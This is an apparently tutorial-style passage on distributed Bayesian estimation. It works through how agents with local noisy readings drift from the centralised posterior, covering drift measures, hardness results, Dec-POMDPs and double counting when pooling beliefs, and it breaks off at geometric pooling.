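# How agents with only local, noisy observations form beliefs about a hidden state, and how far those beliefs drift from the posterior that uses all the data

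## Hidden states, noisy sensors and the posterior that would use all the data

Distributed Bayesian estimation studies how groups of agents estimate a fact about the world that none of them observes directly, when no agent has all the data. An agent can be a sensor node, a robot, a person or a program. Each takes its own noisy readings, exchanges messages with a few neighbours, and forms an estimate from what it has. A single observer with every reading would on average do at least as well as any of them, and usually better. The field's main problem is to find out how much better, and under what conditions the gap stays small.

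Groups of agents with only local, noisy observations are common. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) lists sensor networks that monitor air pollution, detect gas leaks, or track people in offices and animals in the wild. It also describes two robots that clear rubbish from an office. Each robot is unsure whether the bin beside it is full and doesn't know what the other has seen. *Distributed Estimation using Bayesian Consensus Filtering* (Bandyopadhyay and Chung, 2014) covers networked sensors that follow a moving target. *Distributed Bayesian Learning of Dynamic States* (Kayaalp, Bordignon and colleagues, 2022) explains why engineers often avoid sending every reading to one computer: the whole system fails if that computer fails, agents may not want to share raw data, and constant communication with a distant centre takes too many resources.

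### The model

The *hidden state* is the unknown fact. It takes one of finitely many values and may stay fixed or change over time. If it changes, it follows a *transition rule*, a table T(s | s′) of the probability that the state is s now, given that it was s′ one step earlier. Given the previous state, earlier states don't affect this probability, so the state is a Markov chain. A fixed state is the special case in which T puts probability 1 on no change.

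At each step agent k gets a reading x. The agent knows its *likelihood function* Lₖ(x | s), which gives the probability of each possible reading under each state. Oliehoek and Amato distinguish noisy sensors, which give some false readings, from limited sensors, which cannot tell some states apart. The search robots in *Entropy-Gated Belief Coordination for Decentralized Multi-Agent Search Under Intermittent Communication* (Abdelnaby and Leahy, 2026) have sensors that are both noisy and limited. Each sensor covers only the grid cell where the robot stands. It misses a target there 20% of the time and reports a target in an empty cell 10% of the time. A detection therefore multiplies the odds that the target is in that cell by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a blank reading multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

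Another important assumption is that the agents' readings are independent given the state. The readings may still be correlated, because they all respond to the same state. For example, two sensors that are each right 80% of the time agree 68% of the time. The assumption rules out shared errors, such as those of two cameras in the same fog. An observer who assumes independence anyway will count the same evidence twice.

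Suppose three agents are arranged in a line, so that agent 2 can talk to agents 1 and 3, but they cannot talk to each other. The hidden state is 0 or 1 with equal prior probability, and each agent's sensor is correct 80% of the time. This is about the smallest network in which all the problems of larger networks can occur.

### The Bayesian filter

A *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states. The Bayesian filter keeps a belief up to date in two steps. Before a new reading arrives, the agent carries its old belief μ forward through the transition rule:

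η(s) = sum over s′ of T(s | s′) · μ(s′)

Then it multiplies this prediction by the likelihood of the reading x, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

new μ(s) = L(x | s) · η(s) / (sum over all states r of L(x | r) · η(r))

The prediction step applies the law of total probability, and the update step applies Bayes' rule. The update is exact because a reading depends on the past only through the present state.

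Suppose agent 1 has read a 1 and so believes in state 1 with probability 0.8, and the state flips with probability 0.1 at each step. The predicted probability of state 1 at the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second reading of 1 raises the belief to 0.919, and a reading of 0 lowers it to 0.416. If the state were fixed, the same two readings would give 0.941 and 0.5. When the state can flip, the newer reading counts for more because the state may have changed since the older one.

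An agent, even a robot with a poor sensor, can discard its old readings without losing anything, because its belief is a sufficient statistic for the history (Kayaalp, Ghadieh and Sayed, 2023, *Policy Evaluation in Decentralized POMDPs with Belief Sharing*). This is exact only if the transition rule is correct. Abdelnaby and Leahy assume nothing about how their target moves and leave out the prediction step. Their robots therefore treat the target as stationary and never discount old evidence.

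### The centralised posterior

An observer who receives all K readings at every step can run the same filter, but with an update that multiplies the prediction by the product of all the likelihoods, L₁(x₁ | s) × … × L_K(x_K | s). The result is the *centralised posterior*, the Bayesian belief given every agent's observations so far. It is the usual standard for judging a *local belief*, the belief one agent forms from its own observations and the messages it has received.

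The posterior that uses all the data is a good yardstick because an observer who picks the state with the highest posterior probability has the lowest possible probability of error on those data. *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning* (Scala, Carpentiero and colleagues, 2026) restates this classical result. It also defines the posterior without the independence assumption, which requires the joint likelihood of all the readings. If sensors 1 and 2 in the line always made the same mistakes, for instance, their two readings of 1 would give only as much evidence as one reading. Agents in a network usually know only their own likelihoods.

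With two states, the arithmetic is simplest in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, because independent evidence adds on that scale. In the line, each reading of 1 adds ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.386 to the log-odds of state 1, and each reading of 0 subtracts the same amount. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a two-agent version with the same sensors, where rescuers look for a victim on the left or the right. Two signals for the left give that side a posterior of 0.9412, and one signal each way gives 0.5.

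Suppose the three agents read 1, 1 and 0. Before any messages, their local beliefs in state 1 are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The centralised log-odds are 1.386 + 1.386 − 1.386 = 1.386, so the centralised posterior is 0.8. Agents 1 and 2 match it only because the two readings that each of them lacks happen to cancel. If the readings are 1, 1 and 1 instead, agent 1 still has a reading of 1 and a belief of 0.8, but the centralised posterior is 64/65, or 0.985. An agent therefore cannot tell from its own reading whether its belief has drifted from the centralised posterior.

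When agents also act on the state, the problem becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which is much harder to solve. The centralised posterior then conditions on all agents' actions and observations, as in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025).

### The communication graph

The *communication graph* shows which agents can send messages to which. In the line, a message from agent 1 needs two hops to reach agent 3. Most methods also need to fix how heavily each agent weighs what its neighbours send, and they collect these weights in a *combination matrix* A. A simple choice for the line is that each agent gives every neighbour a weight of 1/3 and keeps the remainder for itself:

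| | from agent 1 | from agent 2 | from agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| agent 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| agent 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

All rows and columns sum to one, which makes the matrix *doubly stochastic*. Each agent takes a proper average because the rows sum to one, and no agent's contribution counts for more than another's in the long run because the columns do too.

Suppose each agent holds a number and repeatedly replaces it with this weighted average. (The theory of pooling addresses which function of the beliefs the agents should average.) The eigenvalues of A are the factors by which each round multiplies certain patterns of numbers, and they determine how fast the group agrees. For the line, they are 1, 2/3 and 0. When all three agents hold the same number, nothing changes, so this pattern has eigenvalue 1. The pattern (1, −2, 1), in which the middle agent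 disagrees with both ends, has eigenvalue 0 and vanishes in one round. The pattern (1, 0, −1), in which the two ends disagree, has eigenvalue 2/3, so it shrinks by a third each round and is the disagreement that lasts longest.

The *second eigenvalue* ρ₂, the second-largest in absolute value, therefore determines how fast the averages converge, and here it is 2/3. The weight of agent 3's starting number in agent 1's average after t rounds is 1/3 − ½(2/3)ᵗ. That is 0 after one round, 1/9 after two and 0.325 after ten, and it approaches an equal share of 1/3. Scala and colleagues use the general result that, when every agent can reach every other and at least one keeps some weight on its own number, the weights approach their limits at a geometric rate that the second eigenvalue governs. ρ₂ is 0 if everyone talks to everyone with equal weights, so one round is enough, and 1 if nobody talks,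 so nothing spreads. Convergence is slow in long lines. With the same weighting rule, ten agents in a row have ρ₂ ≈ 0.967, and the slowest disagreement takes about 21 rounds to halve, against fewer than two rounds for three agents.

### Where drift comes from

*Drift* is the gap between a local belief and the centralised posterior. It has three sources.

The most obvious cause of drift is data that the agent has not received. *When to Communicate* (2026) attributes the differences between agents' beliefs to their observing different parts of the environment, and treats these differences as the reason communication is useful. Before the agents exchange any messages, missing data accounts for all the drift in the line.

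Data may also arrive late. Once it arrives, a late reading is as good as a fresh one if the state is fixed, but less accurate about the present if the state changes. With a flip probability of 0.1, a reading that agent 1 took two steps ago is right about the present state only 69% of the time. Agent 3 can have nothing newer from agent 1, while the central observer already has agent 1's current reading, which is right 80% of the time. Kayaalp and colleagues warn that a connected network may not reach agreement when the state changes faster than information can cross the network.

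Finally, an agent can have the data and count it wrongly. Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, describe the best-known form, "rumor propagation" or double counting, in which an agent gets back information it sent and treats it as new evidence. An agent can also make the opposite mistake. If it averages three independent log-odds instead of adding them, it gives each reading a third of its proper weight. Double counting seems to me a worse fault than missing data in a system that acts, because it makes the agent more confident than its evidence allows, while missing data leaves it appropriately unsure.

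### Measuring drift

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

drift = sum over s of posterior(s) · ln(posterior(s) / local(s))

It is zero when the two beliefs are identical and positive otherwise. The table compares an agent that has only its own reading with the centralised posterior, in the two cases above.

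| | readings 1, 1, 0: agent 3 | readings 1, 1, 1: any agent |
|---|---|---|
| local belief in state 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| centralised posterior | 0.8 | 0.985 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.83 | 0.165 |
| total variation | 0.60 | 0.185 |
| log-odds gap | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| same choice of state? | no | yes |

The KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction matters. Kayaalp and colleagues put the posterior first, which weights the disagreement about each state by that state's posterior probability. With the local belief first, the drift for readings 1, 1, 1 would be 0.347 nats, about twice as large. With the posterior first, the average drift of an agent that processes its own data correctly equals the information about the state that the missing readings would have added. In the line, the uncertainty at the start is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. An agent's own reading removes 0.193 of that on average, and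 the other two readings would remove a further 0.219, which is exactly the average drift over all possible readings. The drift becomes infinite if an agent gives probability zero to a state that the posterior still allows. Kayaalp and colleagues require every initial belief to be positive everywhere, so that no agent rules out a state at the outset.

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two beliefs. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference in the probability that the two beliefs give to any event. It also limits how much the expected value of a bet on the state can differ between them. Kalogerias and Petropulu (2016), in *Uniform ε-Stability of Distributed Nonlinear Filtering over DNAs*, measure the gap in the ℓ₁ norm, which is twice the total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the drift,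 measured as KL divergence in nats. For agent 3, this bound is 0.645 and the actual value is 0.60. A bound on drift therefore also bounds total variation, though the reverse fails in general.

The *log-odds gap* is the difference between the agent's log-odds and the posterior's. Without messages, it is the sum of the evidence the agent lacks, so it is the easiest measure to follow through a calculation. It doesn't measure how much the missing evidence matters. The gap is 2.77 in both columns of the table, but in one the agent has the wrong state and in the other it is only too cautious. Over many steps with a fixed state, the gap between an isolated agent and the central observer grows by about 1.66 per step on average, while the drift in nats goes to zero because both become certain of the true state.

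Scala and colleagues found a related problem with ranking methods by their rejection rate, the speed at which belief in the wrong states vanishes, as some researchers had done. Raising a belief to a power b greater than 1 and rescaling it multiplies the rejection rate by b without adding any data. An isolated agent in the line could cube its belief, report 64/65 where it had 0.8, and reject the wrong state as fast as the centralised posterior does. It would still make the same choices, including the same mistakes. By this measure, infinitely many distorted beliefs would beat the exact posterior.

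The last measure is the *probability of a wrong decision*, where each agent picks the state it finds most likely. After one reading, an isolated agent in the line errs 20% of the time. The central observer errs only when at least two of the three sensors are wrong, which happens 10.4% of the time. This is the measure that matters to someone who must choose, but it ignores confidence, so a belief of 0.51 counts the same as a belief of 0.99. It can also show a difference that disappears under the other measures. In a Gaussian two-state problem, Scala and colleagues proved that the ratio of an agent's error probability to the central observer's generally settles above one, even as both probabilities go to zero.

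None of these measures compares an agent's belief with the truth. Suppose the state is 1 and the sensors read 0, 0, 1. The centralised posterior for state 1 is 0.2, while agent 3 gives it 0.8. Agent 3 is right, but only by luck, since the three readings together favour state 0, so its drift is still 0.83 nats. Abdelnaby and Leahy score their robots by the average probability they give to the target's true cell. That measure makes sense for a search team, but it depends on the luck of the readings and the robots' choice of where to look, as well as on how well they use what they have read.

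## What an agent would need to compute the exact posterior

To match the central observer exactly, an agent needs all the information about the hidden state in the other agents' readings. Its neighbours can pass the readings along, which takes little computation but a lot of communication. The agent can instead try to infer the readings from its neighbours' announcements. These take little communication, but in some networks the inference is probably infeasible for any computer.

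### Relaying the readings

Suppose first that the state is fixed. To use a raw reading, an agent needs the likelihood function of the sensor that produced it, and agents usually know only their own sensor's. So it is simpler for each agent to convert its readings into log-odds before sending them. Every agent keeps a table with one row per agent, which holds that agent's total log-odds so far and the number of readings in the total. At each step it sends the whole table to its neighbours. When a neighbour's table arrives, the agent keeps whichever version of each row has the higher count. It adds the log-odds in all the rows to get its overall log-odds for the state. Because a newer total replaces an older one, no reading is counted twice, whatever route it takes.

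With K agents and S states, the table holds K(S − 1) log-odds and K counters, while a message containing only a belief holds S − 1 numbers. For 100 robots searching a grid of 400 cells, a message with the table carries 39,900 log-odds, compared with 399 numbers for a belief alone.

The agent still lags behind the central observer. If messages cross one link per step, agent 1 in the line receives agent 2's readings one step late and agent 3's two steps late, so it always lacks three readings. Each reading adds 0.83 on average to the log-odds of the true state, which puts agent 1 about 2.5 behind. That gap doesn't grow, whereas an isolated agent falls a further 1.66 behind at every step. In general, the number of readings an agent lacks is the sum of its distances to the others, which is 45 for an agent at the end of a row of ten. If the state is fixed, the divergence in nats between the agent's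 posterior and the central observer's shrinks over time, but the agent's error rate stays higher.

If the state changes over time, running totals no longer work, because older readings must count for less. Agents have to relay the log-likelihoods of each reading separately instead, labelled by agent and time step. Each agent keeps its belief as of the last step for which it has everyone's readings, and reruns the filter from there whenever new data arrive. Oliehoek and Amato describe this approach for teams whose data all arrive k steps late, where the belief from k steps ago replaces all older readings. If the agents' actions affect the state, they must relay their actions too.

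Lag causes the most drift just after the state changes. Suppose the state in the three-agent line flips with probability 0.1 per step, all three agents read 0 at the first step, and all three read 1 at the second. The central observer gives state 1 a probability of 0.89. Agent 1 has three of the six readings (0 and 0 from the first step, and its own 1 from the second), and gives state 1 a probability of 0.41. The drift is 0.51 nats, even though agent 1 has updated correctly on the readings it has and no agent has withheld any.

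### Working out readings from announcements

Agents often send something much smaller, such as their current belief or just their best guess. In the line, sending beliefs is enough for every agent to compute the exact posterior. With a fixed state and the readings 1, 1, 0 again, everyone announces a belief in the first round, and since each belief rests on one reading, it reveals that reading. Agent 2 then has all three readings and announces log-odds of 1.386. Agent 1 subtracts its own 1.386 and agent 2's original 1.386, which leaves −1.386, so agent 3's reading must be 0. After two rounds all three agents hold the exact posterior of 0.8.

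The subtraction works because agent 3's reading can reach agent 1 by only one path. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) gives a small network in which subtraction fails. An agent listens to two neighbours. One of them listens to sensors A and B, the other to sensors B and C, and the sensors receive no messages. From the neighbours' beliefs the agent can extract the sums A + B and B + C, but it can't get A + B + C because it doesn't know how much of each sum came from B.

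With sensors that are right 80% of the time, this matters when both sums are zero, which happens 16% of the time. The readings of A, B and C are then either 1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 0. The two patterns are equally likely overall and favour opposite states, so the agent can only ignore them. If its other evidence gives state 1 a probability of 0.8, the centralised posterior is either 0.94 or 0.5, and the drift is 0.08 or 0.22 nats respectively. More rounds don't help, since no agent has anything new to announce, but a direct link from B to the agent solves the problem.

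An agent in any network can compute the best possible belief with a method that Hązła and colleagues call iterated elimination of infeasible signals. The agent lists every combination of readings that the group might have received. For each one, it simulates what every agent would have announced in every round, and it discards those that contradict what its neighbours actually announced. The remaining combinations, weighted by their probabilities, give the exact belief. The running time grows as n²·M^(2n−1)·m·A for n agents, M possible readings, m states and A possible announcements. With twenty agents and two possible readings, states and announcements, that is around 10¹⁵ operations.

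### Why no shortcut is likely

Hązła and colleagues proved that computing the exact posterior is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve thousands of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. This holds even when the state is fixed, each reading has only two possible values and agents make only two rounds of announcements, whether they announce beliefs or best guesses.

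For best guesses, the proof starts from the vertex cover problem. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of its points that touches every edge. It is NP-hard to tell graphs that have a cover with 85% of their points from graphs in which every cover needs 99.9%. The proof turns such a graph into a network of agents:

1. Each point becomes an agent with a private reading of 0 or 1, where 1 is evidence for state 1.
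2. Each edge becomes an agent that listens to the agents at its two ends. The sensor probabilities are such that it announces 1 exactly when at least one of them read 1.
3. A final agent hears every edge agent announce 1. It can infer that the points with a reading of 1 form a vertex cover, but not which cover.
4. If every cover is large, nearly all the points must have read 1, which is very strong evidence for state 1. If a small cover exists, there were very probably fewer 1s and the evidence is weaker.
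5. One more agent supplies evidence for state 0, of a strength midway between the two cases. The final agent should therefore be almost certain of state 1 if every cover is large, and almost certain of state 0 if a small one exists.

An agent that could compute its belief would thus solve the vertex cover problem. Even a rough estimate would be enough, because the two possible beliefs lie at opposite ends of the scale. For best guesses, Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018) strengthened the result to PSPACE-hardness in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory but possibly a very long time, and it contains all of NP. Their proof encodes logical formulas with alternating "for all" and "there exists" clauses, and each additional alternation adds two rounds of announcements.

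These are worst-case results for artificial networks, and the troublesome readings occur with exponentially small probability. Hązła and colleagues left open whether typical cases are hard, so the theorems are weak evidence about ordinary sensor networks. The computation is known to be easy in several kinds of network. In a tree, the agent can subtract as in the line. For a *transitive* network, where each agent directly hears everyone who influences its neighbours, the 2017 paper gives a polynomial-time method. According to the 2018 paper, the computation also takes polynomial time when readings are Gaussian and agents announce their beliefs.

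The hardness also depends on what the agents send. Kayaalp and colleagues say the global posterior is NP-hard to compute even when agents can see each other's private information. That seems too strong for finitely many states, because an agent with labelled log-likelihoods only has to add K numbers per state and run an ordinary filter. The hard part is undoing the mixing when a neighbour has merged several agents' data into one number.

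When agents see each other's actions but not each other's readings, even unlimited computing power doesn't let them match the posterior that uses all the data. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, studied agents who get a new private reading in every period and see what their neighbours did in the last one. He proved that the slowest learner's error probability can't fall faster than a fixed exponential rate, whatever the number of agents, the network or their strategies. By contrast, a central observer of K independent sensors like those in the line has an error exponent of 0.223K per step, which grows without limit as K does. Agents who nearly always act correctly nearly always do the same thing, so their actions reveal little about their readings, and actions that reveal more are more often wrong.

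Teams can still learn a lot from actions. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2026), each agent suggests a joint action, and its teammates discard every belief under which it would have suggested something else. With three agents, two actions and three observations each, one starting belief leads to 12 possible beliefs after one step and about 62 billion after ten, so the algorithm also merges beliefs that are nearly the same. On several standard test problems it did about as well as centralised control, provided the suggestions ruled out enough possible beliefs.

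### Agreeing without the pooled posterior

Agents who keep talking until they agree may not have pooled all their data. The classical result on agreement, from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), is that if two people start from the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A fact is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

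To prove this, we group the possible worlds that each person can't tell apart into cells. Let M be the smallest set of worlds that contains the true one and is common knowledge. M is made up of whole cells of the first person, and that person's posterior is q₁ in each of them. The probability of the event within M is an average of these posteriors, so it is also q₁. By the same argument for the second person, it is q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

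Aumann's theorem assumes that the agents' posteriors are already common knowledge. In 1982 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two people with a common prior can reach that point in finitely many steps by announcing their posteriors back and forth. For example, suppose there are nine equally likely worlds, and two agents estimate the probability that the true world is 3 or 4. The true world is 1. Agent 1 knows only which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the true world, and agent 2 knows only which of the groups 1–4, 5–8 and 9 does.

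- Agent 1 announces 1/3. In worlds 7–9 it would have announced 0, so those are out.
- Agent 2 announces 1/2. In worlds 5 and 6 it would now have announced 0, so those are out too.
- Agent 1 announces 1/3 again. In world 4 it would by now have been certain of the event, so world 4 is out.
- Agent 2 is left with worlds 1–3 and announces 1/3.

Agent 1's second announcement is the same as the first, but it carries new information because it comes after agent 2's announcement. Each round either rules out some worlds or changes nothing, and once nothing changes, the posteriors are common knowledge. Here the announcements leave worlds 1–3, which are also the worlds common to both agents' cells, so the agents end up with the pooled posterior.

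Agents can agree with each other without reaching the posterior that uses all the data. For example, two agents each see a separate fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and the hidden state is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Whatever an agent sees, its posterior probability for each state is 1/2. Both agents announce 1/2 in every round, so neither learns anything. An observer who sees both bits is certain of the state. Each agent's drift is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and further announcements will not reduce it.

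Something similar could happen with a pipe that has a meter at each end, if a leak shows up only as a difference between the two readings. This kind of agreement is not limited to these examples. Lehrer and Samet, in *Agreeing to agree*, studied when two agents can have common knowledge that their posteriors are equal. The main condition is that it can be common knowledge that neither agent can tell whether the event happened, as with the two bits.

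In the exclusive-or example, the readings aren't independent given the state, because once the state is known, either bit determines the other. When readings are independent given the state, two agents who exchange posteriors once reach the pooled posterior, since each can compute the other's log-odds from the posterior it receives. In larger networks this independence isn't enough, as the example of sensors A, B and C showed.

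### Teams that act

So far the agents have only estimated the state. In a Dec-POMDP they also act on it for a shared goal. The model consists of a set of agents, a set of hidden states with a starting distribution, and a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent. At every step each agent chooses an action, and these form the joint action a. The state changes from s to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The team then gets a joint observation o with probability O(o | a, s′), but each agent sees only its own part of o. The team receives a single reward R(s, a). A solution gives each agent a policy, a rule that uses its own history of observations to choose its next action. Together, the policies maximize the expected total reward over h steps.

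A single agent can act optimally on its belief about the state. In a Dec-POMDP this is no longer enough, because the best action also depends on what the others will do, and that depends on what they have observed. Oliehoek and Amato use the example of two agents in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Listening tells an agent which side the tiger is on, correctly 85% of the time. The rewards for opening a door, with the two agents' choices taken together, are:

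| one agent | the other agent | reward |
|---|---|---|
| opens the treasure door | opens the treasure door | +20 |
| opens the treasure door | listens | +9 |
| opens the tiger door | opens the tiger door | −50 |
| opens the tiger door | listens | −101 |
| opens one door | opens the other door | −100 |

Suppose agent 1 has heard the tiger on the left twice, so it believes with probability 0.97 that the tiger is there. With this belief held fixed, the average value of opening the right door still depends on what its partner does. The value is 5.7 if the partner always listens, 11.1 if the partner opens a door after hearing the same side twice and otherwise listens, and −100 if the partner always opens the left door.

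Agent 1 therefore needs a belief over both the state and its partner's history or future policy, which may depend on the partner's belief about agent 1. Oliehoek and Amato point out that such beliefs make sense only once the other agents' policies are fixed. They help someone plan for the whole team, but an agent can't compute one from its observations alone, as it could a belief about the state.

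The number of joint policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. In the tiger problem, the team has 729 joint policies for two steps, about 2 × 10¹⁴ for four and 10⁶⁰ for six. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents are NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. It is proven that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every NEXP problem, whereas the hardness of NP-complete problems depends on the unproven assumption that P ≠ NP.

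The proof uses a puzzle that asks whether a huge grid can be covered with tiles so that neighbouring tiles always match. The environment gives each of two agents a position on the grid, which the other agent can't see, and each must name the tile at its own position. If the two positions are the same or adjacent and the tiles don't fit, the team loses a point. The team can be sure of a perfect score only if both agents have memorised the same correct tiling of the entire grid, so finding the best policies is as hard as solving the puzzle. The agents' observations contain no noise, so the difficulty comes entirely from the agents seeing different things.

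Communication removes that difficulty only if sending messages carries no penalty. Pynadath and Tambe's *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) models agents that can send messages before they act. If messages carry no penalty and arrive instantly and intact, sending every observation is at least as good as any other strategy, because an agent that has all the data can work out what messages any other scheme would have produced and act as it would have under that scheme. The team then behaves like one agent with a single belief, and the planning problem drops to PSPACE-complete, the same as for a single agent that can't see the state. When messages carry a penalty, the problem is NEXP-complete again.

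### A belief that everyone can compute

Most teams fall in between, sharing some of their data, perhaps late, and keeping the rest private. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) shows how to plan for such teams as if there were only one decision-maker. The method uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what all the agents know and gives each agent a *prescription*, a rule that turns the agent's private data into an action.

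Their smallest example has two agents who both see one common bit. Each also sees a private bit and chooses between two actions. An agent's strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits it may see, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and the pair has 256. The coordinator knows the common bit, so it only has to prescribe how each agent's action depends on its private bit. For each value of the common bit, there are 4 such prescriptions per agent and 16 per pair. The coordinator therefore checks 32 options instead of 256 and finds an equally good plan.

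Over many steps, the coordinator keeps a *common-information belief*, which is a joint probability distribution over the current state and the data that agents still hold privately, given everything they have shared. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule each time they share something new. Nayyar and colleagues proved that the team loses nothing if each agent acts only on this belief and its own private data. The team doesn't need a real coordinator, because the belief depends only on shared data and on policies that everyone knows, so each agent can compute it alone and get the same answer.

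The common-information belief leaves out the agents' private data, which the centralised posterior includes. Suppose each agent in the line has read a 1 and shared nothing. The common-information belief gives state 1 a probability of 0.5, while each agent's own belief gives it 0.8 and the centralised posterior gives it 0.985. The method accepts a less accurate shared belief so that the agents agree on it exactly, and relies on the prescriptions to make use of the private data.

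The number of prescriptions makes the computation hard. Suppose the agents in the line relay everything, one link per step, and choose between two actions. Agent 1's readings take two steps to reach agent 3, so agent 1 always has two recent readings that the whole team doesn't yet share. These can take four forms, and a prescription picks an action for each, so agent 1 has 2⁴ = 16 possible prescriptions. Agent 3 is in the same position. Agent 2's readings reach everyone in one step, so it has only one unshared reading and 2² = 4 prescriptions. The team has 16 × 4 × 16 = 1,024 combinations to choose from, even if agent 2's prescriptions ignore what it has just heard from its neighbours. In a row of ten agents, a reading from either end takes nine steps to reach everyone. If we count only its own readings, each end agent then has 2⁹ = 512 possible private histories and 2⁵¹² possible prescriptions.

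## Pooling beliefs without counting evidence twice

Relaying every reading takes a lot of communication, and planning for a whole team takes a lot of computation, so in many systems each agent sends its neighbours only its current belief. Each agent then combines the beliefs it receives with its own using a fixed formula, called a *pooling rule*. But a belief does not include the readings it is based on, so two beliefs may rest partly on the same evidence.

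If they rest on separate evidence, multiplication is exact. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, give the rule for K agents that start from the same prior and whose readings are independent given the state:

posterior(s) ∝ prior(s)^(1−K) · μ₁(s) × … × μ_K(s)

The sign ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one". The formula corrects by a power of the prior because every belief already contains the prior, which should count only once. Suppose state 1 has a prior probability of 0.1, and two agents with sensors that are right 80% of the time both read 1. Each agent then assigns state 1 a probability of 0.31. Multiplying these beliefs and rescaling without the correction gives 0.165, but the correct probability is 0.64. If all states have the same prior probability, the correction has no effect.

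### How the count grows

Suppose agents 1 and 2 in the line both read 1, and leave agent 3 out for now. Each holds odds of 4 to 1 for state 1, and the right pooled odds are 16 to 1. Agent 1 sends its belief to agent 2, which multiplies correctly and gets 16 to 1. Agent 2 then sends this belief back, and agent 1 multiplies it by its own 4 to 1. The result is 64 to 1, as if there had been three readings, because agent 1's own reading has come back to it inside agent 2's belief. If they go on taking turns, the odds grow very quickly:

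| message | receiver's odds for state 1 | equivalent number of readings | drift from the two-reading posterior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 64 | 3 | 0.04 |
| 1 to 2 | 1,024 | 5 | 0.18 |
| 2 to 1 | 65,536 | 8 | 0.43 |
| 1 to 2 | 67 million | 13 | 0.84 |

Each count is the sum of the previous two, so the counts are Fibonacci numbers. When both sensors read 1, the state is 0 one time in 17, no matter how many messages the agents send.

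Double counting can also make a group confident in the wrong state. Suppose six agents each talk only to a seventh in the middle. The middle agent and two others read 1, and the remaining four read 0, so the centralised posterior gives state 0 a probability of 0.8. If every agent multiplies its belief by its neighbours' beliefs in each round, all seven favour state 1 from the third round on. After the fourth round, the middle agent's odds for state 1 are 17 billion to one, because its own reading has come back to it through all six neighbours and been counted often enough to outweigh theirs.

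*Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) points out that agents tracking a moving state can double count because they share its transition model, as well as because messages circulate back to their senders. If two agents both expect a target to go straight and it turns, their predictions are wrong in the same way, even if they have never exchanged a message.

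### Dividing out the shared evidence

The exact remedy is to divide by whatever the two beliefs have in common. If c is the belief that follows from the information both agents already hold, then

combined(s) ∝ μ₁(s) · μ₂(s) / c(s)

The *channel filter* is a way to keep track of c. Each pair of linked agents stores a record of the belief they last agreed on over that link. For agents 1 and 2 it works as follows:

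1. Before any message, the record is the prior, with odds of 1 to 1.
2. Both agents send 4 to 1. Each computes 4 × 4 / 1 = 16, and both store 16 to 1 as the new record.
3. If they exchange beliefs again with no new readings, they get 16 × 16 / 16 = 16, and nothing grows.
4. If agent 1 now reads another 1 and agent 2 reads a 0, they hold odds of 64 and 4. They compute 64 × 4 / 16 = 16, which is right for three 1s and a 0.

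When agent 3 joins, agent 2 keeps a separate record for each of its two links. In log-odds, the method is the same subtraction that works in any tree, and it needs one stored belief per link.

*Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) lists the conditions under which the channel filter recovers the centralised estimate. The communication graph must have no loops, agents must send a message at every step without delay and process incoming messages one at a time, and the models must be linear with Gaussian noise. For a fixed state with finitely many values, the filter can multiply and divide beliefs exactly, so the Gaussian condition isn't needed.

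The condition that the network has no loops matters most. If four agents in a ring all read 1, the correct odds are 4⁴ = 256. After one round, each agent has its own reading and its two neighbours' readings. In the second round, both neighbours pass on the opposite agent's reading, and neither link's record contains it, so it is counted twice. The odds are 4⁵ = 1,024 after that round and 4⁷ = 16,384 after the next, and every further round adds two more surplus readings. The odds grow much more slowly than under plain multiplication, but they still grow without limit.

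In a graph with loops, agents can instead keep a *pedigree*, a list of all the data behind each belief, as *Factor Graphs for Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) suggests. This brings back most of the storage and communication that sending beliefs was supposed to save. Two linked agents must also hold the same record. *Nonlinear Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2022) notes that their records may not match when models are nonlinear, because each robot approximates the model around its own estimate.

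### Geometric pooling

*Geometric pooling* needs no records. Each agent takes a weighted average of the logarithms of the beliefs and rescales:

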